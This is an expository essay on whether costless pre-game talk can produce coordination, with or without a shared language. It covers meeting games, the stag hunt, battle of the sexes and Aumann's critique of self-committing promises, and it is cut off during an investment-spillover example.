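# Can costless talk before a game produce coordination without a shared language?

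## What is the problem, and what does it mean to talk without a shared language?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends partly on what other people choose. "Equilibrium" here means Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. Many of the situations game theory studies are coordination games, which have several equilibria and in which each player wants to match or fit the other's choice. Drivers choosing a side of the road are in one, and so are friends trying to find each other in a city. When all drivers keep to the same side, left or right, nobody gains by switching, so a driver cannot work out from the payoffs alone which side to take.

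An obvious remedy is to talk first. Economists call this cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as costless, nonbinding messages that nobody can verify. Some economists asked why anyone would tell the truth when talk is costless, while others assumed that communication leads players to an efficient equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think both views are wrong, but their argument is mostly about people who speak the same language. Without a shared language, the listener must work out what a message means before she can judge whether it is honest.

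### Two games

In the meeting game, two people want to meet and have n equally good places to choose from. Each gets 1 if they turn up at the same place and 0 if they do not. Their interests coincide completely, but the game is hard to play without talking because there is an equilibrium at each place and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one over another. There are also mixed equilibria, in which the players choose at random. If each picks among all n places with equal probability, neither can do better by picking differently, and they meet with probability 1/n, or one time in four when there are four places.

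Real people often beat those odds because one place stands out. Farrell and Rabin cite the economist Thomas Schelling's example of people who planned to meet in New York but forgot to say where. The leading choice at the time was Grand Central Station. But a conspicuous place need not be a good one. In Farrell and Rabin's own version of the game, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with four eateries. The diner at the railway station stands out, but dinner together there is worth only 1 to each of them, compared with 3 at any of the others. The plain meeting game has no such landmark.

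The second game is the stag hunt. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, separately decide what to hunt. In the table, Artemis's payoff comes first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

These numbers come from the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Catching a stag takes two hunters, so anyone who hunts one alone gets nothing. One hunter can catch hares alone, and they are a little easier to catch when the other hunter is after a stag, so a hare hunter gets 8 in that case and 7 when both hunt hare. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

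Let p be the probability that Calliope hunts stag. Artemis then gets 9p on average from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, from hunting hare. Stag is the better choice only when p is above 7/8, so she should hunt hare even if she is 80 per cent confident that Calliope will hunt stag. At exactly 7/8 she is indifferent, and this gives the game a third equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 7/8. In their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) calculate that each hunter gets 7⅞ on average in this equilibrium, well below the 9 each gets when both hunt stag.

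The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced two notions that describe this tension. A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In this game, that is both hunting stag. In a symmetric game with two actions, a risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to take either. With p at one half, stag has an expected payoff of 4.5 and hare 7.5, so both hunting hare is risk-dominant. *Pre-play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) points out that Harsanyi and Selten used this same game to illustrate the contrast. The two notions need not conflict, but Aumann deliberately chose numbers that make this a hard case. If a hare were instead worth 3 whatever the other hunter did, stag would be the better choice at any p above 1/3, and both hunting stag would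 be payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

The two games are difficult for different reasons. Susan and Roberto would happily go to any of the good restaurants but do not know which one to choose. Artemis and Calliope know which outcome they both like best, but each doubts whether the other will risk it.

### Adding a round of messages

To study talk, game theorists add a message stage before the base game, the one with real payoffs, which creates a new and much larger game. *Language, meaning and games* (Demichelis and Weibull, 2008) sets out a version in which both players first send a message at the same time, each from the same finite set. Both then see the two messages and choose an action, and payoffs depend only on the actions. A strategy therefore has two parts: a message to send, and a rule that gives an action for every possible pair of messages.

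The number of strategies grows quickly. The stag hunt has two strategies without messages. With two available messages, there are four possible message pairs and therefore 2⁴ = 16 rules. Each rule can be combined with either of the two messages to send, which gives 32 strategies. The meeting game with four places and four messages has about 17 billion strategies.

Some of these strategies solve the meeting game. Susan names a place, Roberto goes to it, and they meet every time. Neither would gain by doing anything else. But however much the players talk, useless equilibria also remain. We can build one from any equilibrium of the base game, such as the one in which both hunters go after hares. Suppose each hunter sends a random message and then hunts hare whatever she hears. Artemis can't gain by sending a different message, because Calliope ignores it. She can't gain by hunting something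 else either, because Calliope is hunting hare and the best reply to hare is hare. The same is true for Calliope, so this is an equilibrium of the larger game. Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the players ignore them.

The same argument shows that every equilibrium of the base game survives when talk is added, including the one in which Susan and Roberto pick restaurants at random. Agranov states the general rule in *Communication in Games* that communication can expand the set of equilibrium outcomes, but the babbling equilibria always remain. A communication stage therefore does not by itself make coordination the unique prediction, as Lo (2007) observes in *Language and Coordination Games*. Predicting that talk will lead the hunters to the stag requires a further assumption about how people use words.

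Games with costless talk can also have many equilibria that differ only in which words carry which meanings. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant, Sally, who wants the demanding job only if she has high ability, which is also when the employer wants her to have it. She can say "my ability is high" when it is, and the employer can act on that. It is equally an equilibrium for her to say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, if the employer reads the words the same way. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, calls this multiplicity inessential, because the outcome is the same whichever words the players use. He reserves "essential" for differences in the outcome itself, such as the difference between an informative equilibrium and babbling. The label is fair for players who already have a code, an assignment of messages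 to meanings, but for players without one the inessential multiplicity is the whole difficulty. With n messages and n places there are n! ways to pair them, 24 when n is four, and all of them work equally well if both players use the same one.

### Understanding a message and believing it

Farrell and Rabin regard the babbling equilibrium as absurd in a case like Sally's. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of each other's words, rather than treating them as noise, and then ask why the speaker would want them to think that. This assumes that listeners may disbelieve a message but will always understand it, which economists call the rich-language assumption. The assumption is sensible for two English speakers in a parking garage. But Farrell and Rabin's case against babbling does not apply without a shared language, because a listener who has no usual meaning to start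 from can reasonably ignore the message.

Two separate obstacles can keep costless talk from producing coordination. The meaning problem is that the players have no common code, so the listener cannot tell what a message means. The trust problem is that the listener understands the message but has no reason to believe it.

The meeting game without a language is a pure case of the meaning problem, because Susan wants only to be where Roberto is and he has no reason to doubt her. Suppose each of them privately picks one of the n! codes at random. Susan chooses a restaurant and sends its symbol in her code, and Roberto goes to the restaurant that symbol stands for in his. He is equally likely to go to any of the n restaurants, so they meet with probability 1/n, the same as if she had sent nothing. They could do better by settling on one code beforehand, but that is itself a coordination game.

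If we change Sally's preferences so that she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, we get a pure case of the trust problem. The employer understands "my ability is high" but learns nothing from it, because she would say it either way. The stag hunt between two English speakers is less clear-cut. Calliope knows what "I will hunt stag" means, but she also knows that Artemis wants her to hunt stag whatever Artemis plans to do. Even if Artemis hunts hares, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and only 7 otherwise. Whether the promise deserves belief depends on whether Artemis would want to keep it once Calliope believed it (game theorists then call it self-committing) and whether she would want Calliope to believe it only if it were true (self-signaling).

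An observer may be unable to tell the two problems apart, because in both the listener can act as though no message had arrived. They have different remedies, however. A dictionary would immediately solve the meaning problem in the meeting game, but it would not help the employer listening to the second Sally. Two hunters with no common language have both problems, so a dictionary would solve only one of them.

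The distinction depends on a language already existing. *Meaning in Communication Games* (Blume 2021) separates the meanings that a language supplies in advance from the meanings that arise in play. In the purely game-theoretic sense, a message means whatever the listener infers from it, given her beliefs about the speaker's strategy. If everyone who said "stag" then hunted hares, "stag" would come to mean hare in this sense, and it could be called a lie only by comparison with an earlier meaning. If there was never an earlier meaning, the closest equivalent to disbelief is that a signal never acquires a use.

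### Three degrees of not sharing a language

"No shared language" covers several situations, and they leave the players with different amounts to work with.

Both players see the same four buttons, marked \*, #, & and $, but nothing connects the marks to the restaurants. Blume judges that people with only generic messages like these would fail to communicate, even if their interests were perfectly aligned and however many messages they had. This may be slightly too pessimistic for real people, who can use any resemblance they both notice between the messages and the options. If the buttons were numbered 1 to 4 and the restaurants stood in a row along one street, many pairs would probably arrive at the same code without discussing it. Crawford remarks that it can be difficult to stop experimental subjects from bringing a common language into the laboratory.

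Players with **no common symbols** cannot even count on seeing the same marks. Experimenters produce this condition by scrambling labels, so that the sender presses \* and the listener's screen shows, say, &, under an assignment that neither of them knows. Blume represents the scrambling with a "translation", a mapping from messages sent to messages received, drawn at random from a set of possible mappings. If every one-to-one mapping is equally likely, a single symbol carries no information, because each symbol has the same chance of arriving whichever one the sender chose. Resemblances don't help either. But as long as the mapping stays fixed, a message sent twice arrives as the same symbol both times, so players who meet repeatedly have something to learn from.

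Players may share a language only in part. In *Correlation through Language Games*, Blume (2025) models this by giving each player a "language type", which is the set of messages she can send and a partition of all messages into groups that she can tell apart. She must respond in the same way to any two messages in the same group. Blume calls this non-understanding. In misunderstanding, by contrast, the listener can tell the messages apart but gets their meanings wrong. Farrell and Rabin's example is an American visitor to Greece, where "yes" is "ne" and "no" sounds rather like "okay".

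Blume's main example pairs a physician, Pam, with a lawyer, Leo. Pam can use only medical terms and Leo only legal ones, and each understands the other's vocabulary with probability 2/3. They are about to play Chicken, in which each either yields or presses ahead. If both yield, each gets 4. If only one presses, that player gets 5 and the other gets 2. If both press, each gets 0. In the equilibria without randomising, exactly one of them presses. Players who understand each other fully can use messages as a fair coin. Each picks one of two terms at random, and the combination decides who presses. This earns each player 3.5 on average, and no symmetric arrangement through fully understood public talk does better.

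Pam and Leo both do better because they do not fully understand each other. A player who cannot read the other's term does not know how the coin fell, and so yields. The three outcomes "Pam presses", "Leo presses" and "both yield" then each occur a third of the time, which gives each player 11/3, or about 3.67.

This gain does not extend to coordination games in general. It comes from both players yielding, an outcome that is good for the pair but is not an equilibrium of Chicken. In the meeting game and the stag hunt, the best outcome is already an equilibrium, so incomprehension can only do harm. If Roberto understands Susan with probability 2/3 and otherwise guesses among four places, they meet three times in four instead of every time. The harm can be greater in the stag hunt. Suppose Calliope trusts Artemis completely, but understands "stag" only with probability 2/3 and hunts hare when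 she does not. Artemis will hunt stag only if the probability that Calliope does so is above 7/8, so Artemis always hunts hare. Pam and Leo also share a good deal of knowledge despite their language barrier, since each knows the odds that the other will understand and both know the rule for reading the coin.

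## If the players share a language, does talk lead them to the best outcome?

Once Susan and Roberto speak the same language, they understand each other, and the only remaining problem is whether to trust what the other says. Farrell and Rabin use the town with four eateries to show how a listener can judge this. Dinner together is still worth 3 to each at Eatery 1, 2 or 3 and 1 at the station diner. If they go to different places, anyone who goes to the diner gets −2 and anyone who goes elsewhere gets 0. As they leave the parking garage in separate cars, Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2," and Roberto has to decide whether to believe her.

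### Two tests of a promise

Roberto can ask when Susan would want him to believe her statement. If she is going to Eatery 2, she would, because he will then join her and she will get 3. If she is going somewhere else, she would not, because he would go to the wrong restaurant and she would eat alone. Her statement is self-signaling because she wants him to believe it if and only if it is true.

Roberto can also ask whether Susan would have a reason to keep her word if he believed her. If Susan thinks she has convinced him, she expects him at Eatery 2, so her own best choice is to go there. Her statement is therefore self-committing. Farrell and Rabin point out that a statement is self-committing exactly when the announced action and the listener's best reply form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The test has no counterpart for claims about facts, because being believed by Roberto can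 change Susan's plans, but being believed by the employer doesn't change Sally's ability.

Some promises are neither self-signaling nor self-committing. Suppose Susan and Roberto run a joint enterprise in which each chooses high or low effort. They get 7 each if both choose high and 6 each if both choose low. If only one chooses high, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan says, "I will put in high effort." She wants Roberto to choose high effort whatever she plans to do, so the promise is not self-signaling. It is not self-committing either, because low effort earns her one more than high effort whatever he does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Farrell and Rabin conclude that talk cannot get self-interested players to cooperate in it. The statement "I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signaling, and economists disagree about whether a listener should believe it.

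"I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests, which is enough to solve the restaurant game if only Susan speaks. Suppose both players know that listeners believe messages of this kind, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Susan can then get 3 by naming any of the good restaurants, or 1 by naming the diner, which Roberto would also believe. If she says nothing, she can't get more than 3 and may get much less. So she names a good restaurant. Each player gets 3 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is an equilibrium in which the players would also respond sensibly to messages that nobody ends up sending. The payoffs are unchanged, so only the assumption about how Roberto listens rules out the babbling equilibrium.

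Farrell had already obtained a similar result in 1988 without assuming that the players are in equilibrium. In that model, as Crawford describes it, one player suggests what everyone should do, and the others believe any suggestion that rational players would be willing to follow if they believed it. In a pure coordination game, the players must then reach an efficient equilibrium. Crawford adds that the argument works only for very special games, and that in others talk may produce neither equilibrium nor efficiency.

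### How rich the language must be

All this depends on the rich-language assumption, which is that the players' common language contains the message the speaker wants to send and that the listener understands it.

The word "rich" matters because players can agree on what their messages mean and still have too few of them. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Her employer can hire her for one particular task or, at a higher salary, as a manager who chooses the task. Sally would rather be the manager, and an employer who learned nothing from her would make her one. Yet in one equilibrium she reveals the right task and gets the lower-paid job. This is an equilibrium only because the employer interprets anything she might say, even "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. Once she can make a refusal understood, she refuses. A richer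 language therefore produces less communication here, so assuming a rich language does not always make talk succeed. It does in the restaurant game, because Susan has nothing to hide from Roberto.

### When both players talk at once

Letting Roberto speak too can make coordination harder. Suppose he and Susan play the plain meeting game with n equally good places, and each names a place at the same moment. If they name the same place, they go there; otherwise, they ignore what they said and try again. If both name places at random, they agree with probability 1/n in each round, so the probability that they have still not agreed after T rounds is (1 − 1/n)^T.

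With four places, the chance that they have still not agreed is 75 per cent after one round, about 10 per cent after eight and about 1 per cent after sixteen. If they finish talking without agreeing, they can still guess, which amounts to one more round. One round of simultaneous talk raises their chance of meeting from 1/4 to 7/16, while one sentence from Susan alone would have raised it to 1.

Farrell and Rabin compare this to the "sidewalk shuffle", in which two pedestrians trying to pass each other keep stepping the same way. In a pure coordination game, the difficulty disappears if the players can talk for long enough. They can agree sooner by using what they have already heard. If Susan says Eatery 2 and Roberto says Eatery 3, they can drop the other places and each name one of these two at random. Each later round then gives them an even chance of agreeing, and the chance of failure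 after eight rounds falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. A rule such as "if we disagree, we go to the place with the lower number" would settle the matter in one round. But they would need to share that rule already, because it isn't part of the literal meaning of "I'm off to Eatery 2".

### When they want different things

In the game economists call battle of the sexes, Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers a prize fight. Pat's payoff is listed first.

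| | Chris goes to the opera | Chris goes to the fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Pat goes to the opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pat goes to the fight** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The players can still coordinate if only one of them speaks. If Pat says "I'm going to the opera", the statement passes both tests, and Chris does better to follow than to spend the evening alone. Charness observes that the outcome depends on who gets to speak. If both players speak, each has a reason to announce a different plan. Each announcement may pass both tests on its own, but together they cancel each other out.

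Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, calculated how much the players lose. In his model, they make simultaneous announcements for a fixed number of rounds. They treat the first pair of announcements that fits an equilibrium as the literal truth and ignore every other pair. Farrell also assumes that the players behave symmetrically, since nothing distinguishes their roles at the start. If they never agree, they play the symmetric equilibrium of the base game, in which each goes to his or her own favourite event with probability 2/3. Each then gets only 2/3 on average, less than the 1 a player gets when both go to the other's favourite event.

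With one round of talk, each player in the symmetric equilibrium insists on their favourite event with probability 4/5 and gives way with probability 1/5. A player who insists gets 2 if the other gives way and otherwise gets the fallback, which is worth 2/3, for an average of (1/5 × 2) + (4/5 × 2/3) = 14/15. A player who gives way gets 1 if the other insists and otherwise gets the fallback, for an average of (4/5 × 1) + (1/5 × 2/3) = 14/15. The averages are equal, so neither player has a reason to change. Repeating the calculation backwards from the last round gives the results for longer conversations.

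| Rounds of talk | Chance that each player insists in the first round | Average payoff to each | Chance that they end up together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.667 | 44% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.933 | 62% |
| 2 | 94% | 0.996 | 66% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.99998 | 67% |

Talk helps, but extra rounds soon add little. The more rounds remain, the less a player risks by holding out once more, so in a long conversation both hold out almost every time until near the end. However many rounds they have, each player's average payoff never rises above 1, although reaching each of the two good outcomes half the time would give each of them 1.5. They still fail to coordinate a third of the time.

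The players lose more when they disagree more strongly. If each player's favourite event is worth a and the other event is worth 1, then with unlimited rounds of talk they end up at the same event with probability 2/(a + 1). This is about 95 per cent when a is 1.1 and 50 per cent when a is 3. As Farrell concludes, talk cannot achieve complete coordination if there is even a small amount of conflict.

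Farrell considered two firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one, with "in" and "out" as the messages. The result requires that a firm that stays out gains something when the other enters. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, calls this assumption crucial and rather special, since a firm outside a market would ordinarily earn nothing there whatever its rival did. It might hold if the two firms also compete elsewhere and entry raises the rival's costs. Without it, a firm gains nothing by saying "out", so talk cannot break the deadlock.

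### A floor under the losses

Rabin's (1994) *A Model of Pre-Game Communication* shows that enough talk limits how much players can lose. An equilibrium of the base game is Pareto-efficient if no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. If two players have a long conversation and are in equilibrium, each gets at least as much as he would in the Pareto-efficient equilibrium that is worst for him. Farrell and Rabin's intuition is that a player can do no worse than give up and tell the other to choose.

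The guaranteed minimum payoff depends on the game. In the restaurant game, every efficient equilibrium has a payoff of 3, so the guaranteed minimum is also the best possible result. In battle of the sexes, the minimum is 1, the same payoff that Farrell's players approach as the number of rounds grows. Rabin therefore rejects the claims that communication always produces a Nash equilibrium and that any equilibrium it produces is efficient.

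A fixed custom can do better than this. If Pat and Chris always went to the opera, Pat would get 2 and Chris would get 1, so even Chris would do no worse than after an endless argument. Farrell and Rabin accept that a rigid convention may beat talk when it is unclear who controls the conversation. Custom might also help by narrowing what people argue about. In *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin studies players who negotiate only over a focal set of equilibria and explores how this can make the result more efficient.

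Pat and Chris could even reach an outcome that is both fair and efficient by using their messages as a coin toss, as players of Chicken can. Each says "odd" or "even" at random, and they go to the opera if the words match and to the fight if they differ. Each then gets 1.5 on average. This is an equilibrium of the game with talk, so the losses in Farrell's model come from how he assumes people use their messages. Farrell and Rabin doubt that the fair arrangement would emerge, because they expect each player to argue for his or her favourite. That seems right, though less obviously so if the couple already has a habit of tossing coins.

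Ellingsen and Östling raise a different objection in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*. They accept that symmetric equilibrium play makes some sense in battle of the sexes, but are not convinced that it generally describes how inexperienced people play without talking, because reasoning alone does not bring players to an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin's later work assumes only that players choose actions a rational person could justify, given that the others are rational too. This assumption permits every action in battle of the sexes, so the theory makes no prediction for the game without talk and cannot show that talk improves on silence.

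### Talking until the matter is settled

More recent work reaches more hopeful conclusions by changing what happens during the conversation. In *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, Jamison (2020) models a conversation with no last round. He adapts fictitious play, a learning rule in which a player expects others to act in line with the average of their past actions, by averaging announcements instead.

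The players start with a common forecast of what each will do, perhaps from custom, and in every round each announces an action. An opening announcement is credible if it is self-committing. A later announcement is credible if it is nearly a best reply to either the current forecast of the other player's action or the other player's record of credible announcements. Each credible announcement shifts the forecast slightly, and the players ignore announcements that aren't credible. A player may erase her own record and start again. If the records settle down, the players enter the base game believing them.

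Jamison proves that if such a conversation settles down, it settles almost exactly on a Nash equilibrium. Any Nash equilibrium can result, including a bad one, so this alone does not establish efficiency. Jamison then rules out any way of talking that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. In two-player games without tied payoffs, the conversation must then end at an efficient equilibrium.

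Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ, and the initial forecast strongly favours B. A player who keeps saying "B" will get 1. Saying "A" risks nothing, because nobody earns or loses anything until the talk is over and she can always go back to "B". If the other player says "A" too, each announcement is a best reply to the other's record, and both can keep repeating it until the forecast has moved to A. This may take a long time, but the delay doesn't reduce their payoffs.

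The argument looks less secure for battle of the sexes. Jamison suggests that each player should give way with some very small probability in every round, since one of them eventually will and they will then be at an efficient equilibrium. But against a partner who follows this advice, a player who never gives way gets 2, while one who gives way at the same slow rate gets only 1.5 on average. That makes it hard to dismiss never giving way as an inferior way of talking, and the same temptation to hold out limits Farrell's players.

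Jamison explicitly assumes that everyone takes "action L" to mean action L rather than action R, because the players share enough history or culture to understand each other in a new situation. The model also excludes listeners who ignore credible announcements. It therefore assumes away the problem of meaning and part of the problem of trust, and shows what people can achieve by talking once they understand each other and must take each other seriously.

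### Settling it with one message each

Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, study players who do not know each other's preferences. Pat may like the opera a little or a lot, or may prefer the fight, and only Pat knows which. Heller and Kuzmics look for communication-proof equilibria, meaning that once the players have talked and learned what the talk reveals, talking again would not let them move together to a better equilibrium. One reason to use this standard is that sophisticated people would keep talking as long as they could find such an improvement.

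In the equilibria that meet this condition, the players always choose the same option, choose the one they both prefer whenever there is one, and reveal only which option they prefer, not how strongly. Each player only needs to send one of two messages. For example, Pat and Chris each say "opera" or "fight". If they name the same event, they go to it. If they disagree, they follow a fallback norm, such as going to the opera.

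Neither player has any reason to lie. Someone who prefers the opera is certain to get it by saying so, and could only lose it by saying "fight". Someone who prefers the fight can get it only by saying "fight", and loses nothing by trying. The norm settles every disagreement at once, so there is no further round in which to hold out. The drawback is that the norm ignores how strongly people feel, so someone who slightly prefers the opera will prevail over someone who would hate it. People may also be less consistent than the theory predicts. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a related game and found that players were truthful about 80 per cent of the time.

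The fallback norm settles what Farrell's players could not, because "the opera" picks out the same event for both players. Crawford points out that such labels hide the real difficulty of battle of the sexes, which is that two players in identical positions must end up doing different things. Farrell's firms say only "in" or "out". If both say "in", a norm has to favour one firm over the other, but nothing in the game distinguishes them.

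Heller and Kuzmics assume less about language than Jamison does. Their messages have no preset meaning. A message comes to mean "I prefer the opera" because people who prefer the opera send it, so any two marks would work. But in equilibrium, the players already use the marks the same way and already follow the same norm when they disagree. If Pat and Chris used opposite codes, a shared wish to see the opera would look like a disagreement. The theory explains why players would keep a good arrangement once they had it, but not how two strangers would arrive at one.

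Farrell and Rabin think talk often makes players better off by helping them avoid misunderstandings and coordination failures. But they say it does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium or an efficient outcome, even when the players can talk without limit, because players who rank the equilibria differently can lose much of what they stood to gain while they argue over which one to choose.

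## Can a promise to hunt stag be believed?

Artemis and Calliope both do best if they hunt stag together, which gives each of them a payoff of 9. When Artemis says "I will hunt stag", Calliope understands her. Yet Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* that the promise should not change what Calliope does.

### Why a hare hunter would make the same promise

Suppose Artemis has decided to hunt hares, perhaps because she doubts that Calliope will risk the stag. She would still like Calliope to hunt stag, because that raises Artemis's payoff from 7 to 8. If saying "I will hunt stag" makes that even slightly more likely, she will say it. Now suppose Artemis has decided to hunt stag. She needs Calliope to join her, so she will say the same thing.

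Calliope can work out that Artemis would make the promise in either case, so hearing it doesn't tell her which case she is in. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, imagine the listener thinking "He would say that anyway". The listener learns only what the speaker wants the listener to do, which was already clear from the payoffs. Calliope is therefore as unsure as before, and she should hunt hares unless she already put the chance that Artemis would hunt stag above 7/8. Promises from both hunters don't help, because the same reasoning applies to each. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

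Artemis would keep her promise if Calliope believed it, because she would then expect Calliope to hunt stag. Joining her would get Artemis 9, while hunting hares would get her only 8. The promise is therefore self-committing, and fails only the test of self-signaling.

So Artemis has a reason to lie only if she doubts that Calliope will believe her. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) describes a speaker who thinks the listener will probably ignore the message and play safe, but may believe it. Let q be the probability that Calliope believes the promise and hunts stag. If Artemis makes the promise and keeps it, she gets 9q on average. If she makes it and hunts hares, she gets 7 + q. If she admits she will hunt hares and Calliope does the same, she gets 7. When q is one half, these come to 4.5, 7.5 and 7, so lying is her best option. The same is true for any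 q above zero and below 7/8.

The argument is circular, but that doesn't refute it. Artemis lies because she expects Calliope not to believe her, and Calliope doesn't believe her because she expects a lie. If they trusted each other, Artemis would keep her promise and Calliope would be right to believe it. Charness therefore considers both views internally consistent and says the outcome depends on the players' beliefs.

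Harsanyi came to agree with Aumann. As Clark and colleagues note, Harsanyi and Selten had already written in 1988 that free communication might not lead players to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Anyone who thought rational players should choose that equilibrium therefore had to make the choice part of the definition of rationality, as Harsanyi and Selten did. According to Charness, by 1995 Harsanyi had dropped payoff dominance and was selecting equilibria by risk dominance alone, citing Aumann's arguments as his reason.

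The same structure appears in more ordinary settings. Baliga and Morris give the example of a bank's depositors, each of whom wants the others to leave their money in the bank. A depositor would therefore say she was leaving hers there even if she were about to withdraw it. Farrell and Rabin consider two rival firms, one of which proposes that both cut output to keep prices high and go back to competing if either cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, this is an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that intends to cheat would make the same proposal, because it would profit for one period while its rival held back. The proposal becomes self-signaling only if the punishment leaves the cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if the two had never stopped competing.

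Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense support antitrust law's disapproval of competitors discussing prices. They also suspect that talk would help a good deal in getting Artemis and Calliope to hunt stag, though they admit that Aumann's argument has force. Their suspicion is a judgement about how people behave, and it does not show what, if anything, is wrong with the argument.

### Has Artemis already decided?

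Farrell's 1988 reply was about the order in which Artemis makes her decisions. In the passage Charness quotes, Farrell calls Aumann's criticism "compelling" if a player chooses a move first and a message afterwards. If the message comes first, he says only that "matters are rather unclear".

The order matters because Aumann's argument assumes that Artemis decides to hunt hares before she speaks, so her message can affect only what Calliope does. If Artemis speaks while she is still undecided, the message can also affect her own choice, because she will prefer stag if she thinks she has persuaded Calliope.

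Schlag and Vida (2020) model each case in *Believing When Credible*. When Artemis talks about her intentions, she sends a message, then secretly chooses what to hunt, and then Calliope chooses. When Artemis talks about past play, she secretly chooses first, then sends the message. In an earlier version of the model, *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria* (2013), Schlag and Vida called the second case talk about commitments.

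In both cases Artemis also announces a "language", meaning the list of things she might have said. Each message names one or more actions, and each action appears in exactly one message. The stag hunt allows only two languages. The detailed language contains "I hunt stag" and "I hunt hares". The other contains only "I hunt stag or hares", which tells Calliope nothing. A language is credible if, in some equilibrium, Artemis would use every message in it truthfully and Calliope would believe every one. Schlag and Vida assume that Calliope always believes messages from a credible language.

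Suppose Artemis is talking about her intentions. If she says "hares" and Calliope believes her, Calliope hunts hares, and Artemis does best to hunt hares too, for 7 instead of 0. If she says "stag" and Calliope believes her, Artemis does best to hunt stag, for 9 instead of 8. In both cases Artemis does best to do what she said, so the detailed language is credible. She can always use that language to say "stag" and get 9, so she will not accept less, and both hunt stag in every equilibrium that meets Schlag and Vida's conditions. In one equilibrium she uses the vague message and they still hunt stag, because both know that she could have been specific.

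Now suppose Artemis has already committed to hunting hares. If Calliope would believe the detailed messages, Artemis would say "stag", because that gets her 8 instead of 7. The detailed language is therefore no longer credible, and only the empty one is left. All three equilibria of the base game remain, including the one in which both hunt hares.

This confirms that the order can matter, but it does not show that Aumann was wrong about undecided speakers. In Aumann's argument, Artemis lies because she thinks Calliope might ignore her. Schlag and Vida rule that out by assuming that Calliope believes any message from a credible language. If she does, a promise about the future only needs to be self-committing, and in their 2013 paper they say self-signaling is not relevant to talk about intentions. Someone who shares Aumann's doubts would reject their assumption.

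Schlag and Vida's definition of credibility also has the odd consequence that talk about intentions can fail to rule out poor equilibria even when the two players receive identical payoffs in every outcome. In their three-by-three example, the best outcome pays each player 5, and the speaker reaches it by choosing an action called T. The game has two other equilibria, both mixed, which pay only 5/7 and 41/60, and in both of them the speaker sometimes chooses T. Since she plays T at least some of the time in every equilibrium, she could never credibly say "I will not play T". A language is credible only if every message in it is, so she can't use one that separates T from her other actions, and neither poor equilibrium is ruled out. If she speaks after choosing, she has no reason to misreport her choice, and the players always get 5.

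Two people with identical interests seem unlikely to fail for this reason. In the 2013 version, Schlag and Vida also tried a weaker test, which lets the listener be wrong about what the speaker would do after a message she never sends. Under that test, talk about intentions leads to the best outcome in every game of common interest. The result for the stag hunt is the same under either test, so the strange case mostly reflects how the test is defined.

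Calliope usually can't see whether Artemis has made up her mind. Suppose the probability that Artemis has already committed to hares is r. She will say "stag" whether she is committed or undecided. Even if Calliope trusts an undecided Artemis to keep her word, the chance that Artemis hunts stag is only 1 − r, so Calliope should hunt hares whenever r is above 1/8.

### Speakers who could never keep the promise

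Baliga and Morris use the possibility of a committed speaker to state Aumann's objection without any special theory of how people listen. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest in a new technology. Investing costs a firm 90 and returns 100 if both firms invest and nothing otherwise. Each firm also receives a spillover, x, when the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. The spillover may be positive, if the investment brings more customers to the area, or negative, if one firm's new software causes problems for its partner.

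| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 invests** | 10 + x, 10 + x | −90, x |
| **Firm 1 does not invest** | x, −90 | 0, 0 |

Firm 1 may instead have a cost of 110, in which case it never invests, because it would lose money even if firm 2 invested too. Only firm 1 knows which cost it has, but both firms know that the cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5. Firm 2's cost is always 90.

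Without talk, neither firm invests. Even if firm 1 invests whenever its cost is low, firm 2 would lose 10 on average by investing, because it would gain 10 four times in five and lose 90 otherwise. So firm 2 stays out, and firm 1 then has no reason to invest either. The spillover doesn't affect this calculation, because whether firm 2 receives it depends only on what firm 1 does.

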